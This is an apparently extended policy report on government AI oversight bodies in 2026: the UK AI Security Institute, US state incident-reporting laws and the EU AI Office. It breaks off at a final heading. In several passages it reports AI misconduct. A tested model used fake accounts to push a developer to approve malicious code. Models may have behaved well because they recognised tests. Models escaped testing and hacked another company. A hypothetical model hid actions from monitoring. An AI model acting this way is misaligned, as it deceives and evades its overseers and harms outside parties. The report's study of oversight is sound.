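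Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with wide participation to become a standard that companies are blamed for not meeting. The FDA's consultations on engineered crops show that companies can be expected to take part in a voluntary scheme for decades without a law requiring it. That expectation may be less stable for AI, because it depends on who holds a few offices. The next commerce secretary could stop sending letters without asking Congress, or send many more.

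None of this compulsion came from the centre. The power belonged to the export bureau, and the order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter. This counts against the simplest form of the claim that early offices become a base for stronger oversight. But the government acted under a doubtful legal theory and lifted the controls within three weeks, in exchange for promises that somebody will have to check. If a court rejects the next letter, Congress will have a stronger reason to write a proper testing law, and the centre's staff are among the few people in government who could advise it on what to require.

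## The UK AI Security Institute: more money and staff, no legal powers

The British government has given the UK AI Security Institute much of what the US centre lacks, including a larger budget, about 100 staff and the prime minister's attention. The institute also still publishes its research. But it can't legally require developers to hand over their models, and in September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to new American models.

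### From taskforce to Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The office had already changed its name more than once, and a committee chair complained to officials about the "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

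The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement dropped bias in AI systems and freedom of speech from the institute's work. It kept the research on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and added a team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. In practice, the institute has continued to define its subject fairly broadly. Its website features a large study, published in Science, of how chatbots persuade people.

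The institute has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, but its legal position is no safer than the US centre's. It is a directorate within a government department, so ministers can rename, reorganise or close it without a vote in Parliament.

### Budget, staff and pay

The comparisons by Transformer and ABC News imply that the British institute has a budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. That is almost six times the US centre's funding with its temporary loan and about eight times without it. The loan period is over, so the higher ratio now describes the gap better. The ratio would be ten if the British budget were $100 million, which a different year or exchange rate could produce. The taskforce's £100 million is a poor basis for comparison because it was not a yearly budget.

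The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not give the institute's share.

The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2025 it advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000, and more than half of that top package was an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The private sector pays more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has brought top technical people into government. That fits Gailmard and Patty's account of officials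 who care about policy as well as pay.

Money also affects what a tester finds, because a model given more computing time may complete an attack that it would fail to complete in a cheaper test. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests could understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An underfunded office could therefore do more harm than no office if its results persuade ministers that a dangerous model is safe.

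By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards were improving but that every system tested remained vulnerable.

### Influence on developers and ministers

When a developer shares a model before release, the institute's testers try to break its safeguards, and the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities found this way, some of which appear in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models. Developers have a reason to cooperate even without a law, because it is better to learn of a weakness from a government tester than from a criminal.

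The institute also influences how others test AI. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. A future regulator could use it too, whether or not that regulator was the institute.

The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defending British networks, and several of its leaders have held other senior roles in government. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed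 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Personal links like these are easier to lose than a statutory right to attend meetings.

The link to the prime minister did not depend on her alone. In late November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI in a letter that he asked them to publish (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

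The US centre had no comparable success in 2026. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and he did not announce any duty to accept that help.

The institute's lack of legal powers is a problem when it disagrees with a developer. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour might not continue in ordinary use. The institute can publish its view, which the US centre can't count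 on doing for American models, but the company still decides whether to release the model. The incident was also awkward for the institute because its test affected an outsider.

### The promised law

After the 2024 election, the new Labour government promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and to codify the institute in law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains that codifying the institute was meant to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. So even if the government had codified it, the institute might not have gained any power to demand a model. That power would more likely have come from the binding rules.

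The government started drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. But Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety by November 2026, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirms.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
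| Promised frontier AI law | Bind developers and codify the institute | Not enacted |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban superintelligent AI and make the government monitor work that could lead to it | Proposed by a Labour MP, not the government |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours | Government bill, still to pass |

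In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness defended the slower approach, saying the aim was to build capability in the public sector first, "not least through the AI Security Institute", and then to regulate quickly where things went wrong. This is close to the platform claim. But the institute had been testing models for three years by November 2026, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain the delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers have to make those decisions, although a testing office can inform them.

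The committee called the institute's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a release. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any of these. In July a research group had asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute itself into the regulator. That would use the institute's expertise, but companies might become less frank with testers who could penalise them.

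The committee's report is modest evidence for the claim that early offices become a base for stronger oversight. The committee could point to a working institute and describe exactly what it could not do, which would have been harder without such an office. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its answer is due in January 2027. Dunlop's voluntary drug committee had worked for more than four years before Parliament passed the Medicines Act, so by that standard the institute's lack of legal powers is not yet unusual.

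### South Korea and Germany

South Korea has given its AI safety institute a basis in law, as Britain promised to do for its own. The government opened the institute inside a state research body in November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Developers report the results to the science ministry, which also enforces the law. A company that defies the ministry's order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be a small sum for a frontier developer.

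Korea's institute had existed for only a month when the act passed, so its experience can't have shaped the law much. This suggests that a country can create an expert office and binding duties together, without waiting for one to lead to the other.

Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. It will work under different conditions from the British one, because EU law already binds developers of general-purpose models and the European AI Office supervises them. German testers could therefore supply evidence to a regulator with the power to act on it.

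### Forty days without early access

Doubts about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not provided models for testing, despite agreeing to at Bletchley Park. The committee also asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested and whether it had requested changes (Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*). The institute later published its general findings in a report on trends, but a list of the changes it requested would show more clearly whether developers act on its advice.

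On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to selected American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Not all cooperation had stopped, since the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week. When reporters asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

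Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1, which the company's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with stricter safeguards. British testers could presumably use it like any other customer, but the safeguards block some of the biological and cyber tasks that testers most need to try. The company had outside testing from METR, an American nonprofit, so the British institute was not the only independent check available.

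The cause became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report.

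The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), gives no reason for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from Politico's report. The gap is 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

The institute's money and connections did not prevent it from being refused access. They may have helped to end the refusal, since British ministers had a respected office to argue for and Americans also benefit from the weaknesses the institute finds, but the US government made the decision to restore access.

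A British law might not have done much better in this case. The obvious law would require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, so it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. It could have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if they were on sale in Britain, but their developers would have faced a British duty to share them and an American request not to. They would probably have delayed the British launch, especially after the Commerce Department's export controls in June. Legal powers would help more against a company that wanted British customers but refused testing for its own reasons. The institute has not yet faced a clear public case like that.

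Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help British firms that evaluate AI systems, and to study ways of verifying developers' claims and tracing what AI agents do. Ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate before it could help those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every American developer refused early access, the institute could still study similar abilities in open-weight models about half a year after they appeared in closed ones, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their models. That delay may be too long if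 a model can find security flaws faster than people can fix them.

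## Incident reporting: the lapsed federal rule and the new state offices

A testing office can find out what a model does under test, but a government mostly depends on developers' reports to learn what goes wrong afterwards. In 2024 the United States nearly adopted a federal duty to report on frontier models, but it now has laws in three states instead.

### The federal rule that never took effect

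President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what it can produce. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) explains that the order called for a compulsory survey of companies that develop advanced models or own large computing clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and later restricted Anthropic's models, was responsible for the survey.

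The bureau published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The rule would have required companies to file quarterly reports and, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, to answer the bureau's questions about them. The comment period closed on 11 October. About three months later President Trump revoked the order, and no final rule followed. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rulemaking, still listed the rule as a proposal in early 2026.

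The rule's legal basis was open to challenge because a survey of the industrial base is supposed to tell the government what industry can supply in an emergency. A permanent duty to report every quarter on commercial products looks more like regulation, which normally needs a statute written for the purpose. The bureau could have answered that frontier models have military uses and that it was collecting information without restricting anyone. No court ruled on these arguments because the bureau never completed the rule.

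The federal rule's timing was a more immediate weakness. Like the FDA's 2001 proposal on engineered crops, it came from an outgoing administration, so the next president's officials could stop it just by leaving it unfinished.

The failure of the 2024 proposal may have mattered in June 2026, when the same bureau restricted Mythos and Fable. Under the proposal, the bureau would probably have had several quarterly reports from Anthropic and an established right to ask questions, though better information might not have changed the decision.

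California and New York now use the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations to define a frontier model. So a measure can influence later laws even if it leaves no office to run them.

### Three state laws and four kinds of power

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as building on the California and New York laws to create a national standard led by the states.

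| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | The agency and the attorney general |
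| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The deadlines differ by more than the table suggests because they start at different points. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. In Illinois, according to Skadden, the 72 hours start once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A Californian developer could spend two weeks establishing what happened and then argue that the 15 days had only just begun. When someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable safety authority.

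In California, Cal OES receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only those with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer faces no fine under the act if it fails to report.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a larger role. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that drafts also let that office change by regulation which companies the law covered. Under the final act, the state's Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations on coverage, which only the legislature can adopt. Cal OES can make regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard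 in place of the state's.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how New York also moved the reports away from its attorney general. But the state gave the new recipient much more power. The Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity". An office with rulemaking power can supply the missing detail later, so her objection may have left the office stronger than a more precise statute would have. The attorney general keeps some enforcement powers over large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

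Illinois followed California closely on incident reports. Its agency must set up a channel for developers and the public to report incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists required report contents that match California's nearly word for word. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the agency shares oversight and enforcement with the attorney general. Developers must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

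Illinois added an audit requirement, but a developer has to send the agency only the redacted version of the audit report, which it also publishes. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

Illinois went further than California, which fits the hope that a modest law leads to a stronger one. But when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Cal OES had been receiving reports for only six months and had not yet published anything about them, so legislators could copy California's text but learn almost nothing from its office's results.

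### Two posts at Cal OES

Cal OES, which coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes, has about 1,900 posts and a budget of $3 billion. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for the office to run the AI reporting channels, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations.

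The state planned to give the attorney general's department $2.2 million and eight posts to enforce the AI law, four times as many posts as for receiving the reports. All the money would come from the state's general fund. New York will instead charge large developers for its office. Cutting that office's budget would mainly save the developers money, so the state will probably be less tempted to do it.

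The allocation is small partly because legislators gave Cal OES a new technical duty without seeing an estimate of its cost. The administration told the committee that late amendments to the bill had kept that cost out of the estimates. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving the request open.

Cal OES has opened its portal. On the page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, it invites developers and members of the public to file confidentially through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees. Developers can use the portal for incident reports and their regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The governor also proposed two more posts to write an AI cybersecurity guide for that centre, which would give the AI reporting staff some colleagues in a related field.

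At least one person with relevant experience has joined the office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives detailed advice on how California should carry out the law. Michael Chen, one of its thirteen authors, contributed while at Oxford and now works at Cal OES. Another author has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Cal OES can therefore recruit from the small group of people who have studied these laws closely, but the developers are recruiting from it too.

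By early December 2026, California had not published a count of the reports it had received, and no enforcement case had become public. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly incident report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's duties have not started, so California's office is the only one of the three with a record to judge, and almost all of that record is still confidential.

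In one test of the law's enforcement, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports this as an allegation, not a finding. The law makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, but only the attorney general can sue under the act, so the Midas Project cannot.

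### The hack that did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. California's reporting law did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The act's definitions help explain the gap. A critical safety incident must be one of four things:

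1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

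California's definition of an incident, like the mine safety laws passed after explosions, focuses mainly on the worst outcomes. It may not cover a model that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers if the model hurts nobody, does far less than $1 billion in damage, and deceives no one at its own developer. Yet reporting systems exist to collect this sort of near miss.

The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights even if it only damages property. Using that wording for the reporting duty would have been a small change, although it would still not have covered a break-in where no weights were stolen.

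The yearly review of definitions may not fix this. The law tells the Department of Technology to review only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These terms determine which companies the law covers, and it clearly covered OpenAI. The list doesn't include "critical safety incident", the definition that failed. The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* shows that it stopped taking public comments at the end of May 2026, before the hack became a public controversy.

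The hack did lead to calls for a stronger law. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the act, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. His order revived parts of a tougher AI safety bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters (2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

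This sequence gives the platform claim some support. California already had a law to amend and agencies to instruct, so the response could begin within weeks. But the hack created the pressure, and some of the content came from the vetoed bill. Nothing public suggests that Cal OES noticed the gap before Wiener did, or that its reports influenced the governor. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can drop the order.

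### One report from developer to legislature

Suppose a developer discovers on 4 January 2027 that a model it uses for its own research has been hiding actions from the company's monitoring software. Staff have to decide whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If they decide it doesn't, the developer has no duty to report, and the state may never learn of it. An employee whose job includes managing such risks is legally protected from retaliation for going to the attorney general, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial or that the company has broken the law.

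If the staff decide that the incident counts, the report is due by 19 January. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe what it has changed to prevent a repeat. Fifteen days may be too short to establish the cause. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but the act doesn't require one.

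Cal OES must then review the report. The lapsed federal rule would have let the export bureau demand documents and make the developer answer questions, but the act gives Cal OES no express power to do either. Its staff can still phone to ask questions, as Dunlop's drug committee did in Britain, but that committee could refuse to clear a drug if the answers were poor. A developer has less reason to give Cal OES full answers to inconvenient questions.

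The office may forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after considering trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't, legislators will learn of the incident only through the January 2028 annual report, in combined, anonymous form. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company from being identified. A legislator who read "One developer reported that a model evaded monitoring" would learn that such incidents happen, but not which rule would have prevented this one.

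A bill could follow in 2028. If the governor signed it in September and it took effect the next January, as happened with the original act, the new rule would come almost two years after the incident. Frontier models would have changed a lot by then. The process can also fail at any step. If detection, classification, review, forwarding and legislation each succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of incidents would lead to a useful change in the law.

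New York's office can make rules itself, so it may be able to require fuller reports after seeing a few bad ones, without waiting for the legislature. That power could matter more than the state's faster, three-day deadline, which does not make reports more complete. It also means that a capable office would achieve much more in New York than in California, while a poor one could do more damage.

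### Can a state handle these reports?

One argument against state offices is that the reports they hold are sensitive. A good report might explain how a model got past its developer's safeguards, which would be useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. If three states hold copies, all three have to protect them. State officials also can't easily check whether the National Security Agency already knows about a weakness. Two people at Cal OES can't cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control in any depth.

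Cal OES's record with another technical project adds to the doubt. The office first expected to finish a new emergency telephone system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 it had spent about $457 million, paused the project after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and moved the completion date to 2030. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee complained that earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems. A different part of the office runs that project, so its record is weak evidence about the AI staff, but it is a better reason to doubt that Cal OES will always be frank with legislators when something goes wrong.

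California can answer the worry about secrecy fairly well. The act lets only staff with a specific need see internal-use reports, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. Cal OES already carries out the state's homeland security strategy and oversees its cybersecurity centre and threat assessment system, so it is used to handling sensitive information. The four required items also contain little that a thief could use, though the same lack of detail makes the reports poor evidence.

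The states' stronger argument is that their reporting rules don't duplicate a general federal duty, because none exists. The federal government has more expertise and better access to intelligence, but the export bureau never finished its reporting rule, and Anthropic's later promise to report malicious activity binds only Anthropic. If California waited for a more suitable office to collect the reports, developers would decide for themselves what to tell the government until then.

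Some people who don't want strict regulation also support the approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument for disclosure applies whether a state or the federal government collects the information.

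Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the present system is incomplete. They describe California's law as a way out of a dilemma, since acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They would make companies produce evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. They also say that California needs better capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. On the evidence of 2026, the information is the more urgent need, because nobody was required to report a hack to Cal OES, so better staff there could not have reviewed it.

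### How federal law could strand the offices

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A clause in California's act limits it to whatever federal law leaves in place. The state likewise bars its cities and counties from enforcing rules on catastrophic AI risk that they adopted after the start of 2025.

Congress could end a state office's reporting work without abolishing the office. If a federal law cancelled the reporting duties, Cal OES would still have its portal and perhaps its two posts, but developers could stop submitting reports. New York's office is more vulnerable because it is funded by fees on the developers that the act covers. This arrangement protects it from the state's budget committees, but a federal law that removed the developers' duties would probably remove the fees as well.

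The effect would depend on the wording. If the House draft with a three-year override became law in mid-2027 and covered these duties, it would close New York's reporting channel after about six months and keep Illinois from opening its own until 2030. Trained staff could find other work during those three years. The three detailed proposals before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place.

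Some people who want federal regulation object to losing state laws in exchange. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft Great American AI Act, which would let the US centre license auditors, the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI safety, but judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws. Watney quotes Bullock as one of two scholars in favour of building government capacity, so Bullock's objection doesn't come from a dislike of federal institutions.

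The federal government could also block individual reports without a new statute. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract barred a company from disclosing how a model behaved in government work, Cal OES might never learn of an incident there. This exception could become more important as federal agencies buy more AI.

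A milder outcome is that the federal government sets its own reporting standard and California accepts it as equivalent. Developers could then file under the federal standard, and failing to meet it would still violate California's act. But the federal standard would not have to require that California receive any reports, so Cal OES could remain formally in charge yet lose its source of information. New York avoids this by requiring copies. The lapsed 2024 rule would probably not have qualified in either state, because a quarterly report can arrive months after an incident.

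CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as experiments that could serve as a blueprint for a single federal law. It finds that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice passed. A federal law built on that blueprint could preempt the state offices and still use what they had learned, especially if the federal government hired their staff. But the offices need time to learn first. California's first yearly report is due two days before this Congress ends, New York's is due a year later, and Illinois has nothing to report yet. If Congress overrides the states early in 2027, it will have three statutes to copy from and almost no evidence of how well any of them works.

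## The European AI Office: a new body with binding powers

The American states gave their offices reports to read, and Britain gave its institute money and staff, but the European Union started with a binding law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the same year the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an AI Office to enforce the parts on general-purpose models. The act gave the office its legal powers, but the office had to wait to use them because developers' duties began a year before anyone could enforce them.

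### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department and is not a separate agency. The Commission legally holds the powers over general-purpose models, and the office exercises them on its behalf. The office works under Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

This arrangement gives the office access to senior politicians but little independence from them. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, so fining one could become part of a larger trade dispute. The US Bureau of Mines lost its safety powers because of fears about a similar conflict of interest.

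The office has some outside checks. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The panel can also alert the office to systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most of the experts are academics with renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can't make the office act on their warnings, and they have signed confidentiality declarations, which may limit what they can say in public if it ignores them.

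### Powers over a general-purpose model

Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, identifies which articles of the act correspond to these powers.

| Power | Article | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Several requests since 24 August |
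| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk | 93 | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine a developer | 101 | None |

An evaluation under Article 92 is the nearest European equivalent of the tests that the US centre and the UK institute run by agreement with developers, but a developer can't lawfully refuse an Article 92 evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts to help with evaluations. It also sets the procedure for fines, including a developer's right to answer preliminary findings.

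The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order would work well for a model that customers use through the developer's servers, but it could not retrieve an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

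The act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. They must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the office should at least hear about those models early.

### The code of practice

The act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the procedure. Under its safety chapter, a developer should decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test each model against that level, and report the results to the AI Office. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

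Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the act in another way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it is complying, but the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, so the office could still find that a company that followed the code had broken the law.

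The Commission can update some of the law by itself, through delegated acts. It can change the thresholds for which models count as posing systemic risk, the criteria for adding other models, and the lists of documents that developers must prepare. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block such a change within three months, or six if either extends the period. Either can also revoke the power.

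Changing the developers' basic duties, the Commission's enforcement powers or the ceiling on fines takes a new law. If the office concluded from its evaluations that developers should get a model tested by outsiders before using it internally, it could propose adding this to the code, but a developer could decline to sign the new version. The office therefore has plenty of discretion over which models the rules cover but much less over what they require.

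### The omnibus: later duties, a larger office

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a package known as the digital omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the office's enforcement powers began. It postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The rules for these systems will apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, a delay of a year.

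The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while legislators were still negotiating the package, had predicted that the delay would not affect the office's powers over those models.

The same law gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can make a company's promises binding, and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies certain orders. For the company with a €20 billion turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

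So the office grew while many of the rules it would enforce were postponed. But the omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date those bans began. Some existing rules already apply, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Still, the office can do little with its new powers over high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

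The omnibus modestly supports the platform claim. Legislators were trying to reduce the burden on business, yet they gave an existing office new powers, partly because the Commission already supervised the models these systems run on. But they were choosing who should enforce rules the EU had already adopted, and most of those rules did not become stricter.

The preamble attributes the postponement of the binding rules to late technical standards and the slow creation of the national authorities that were supposed to apply them. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

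### Forty specialists

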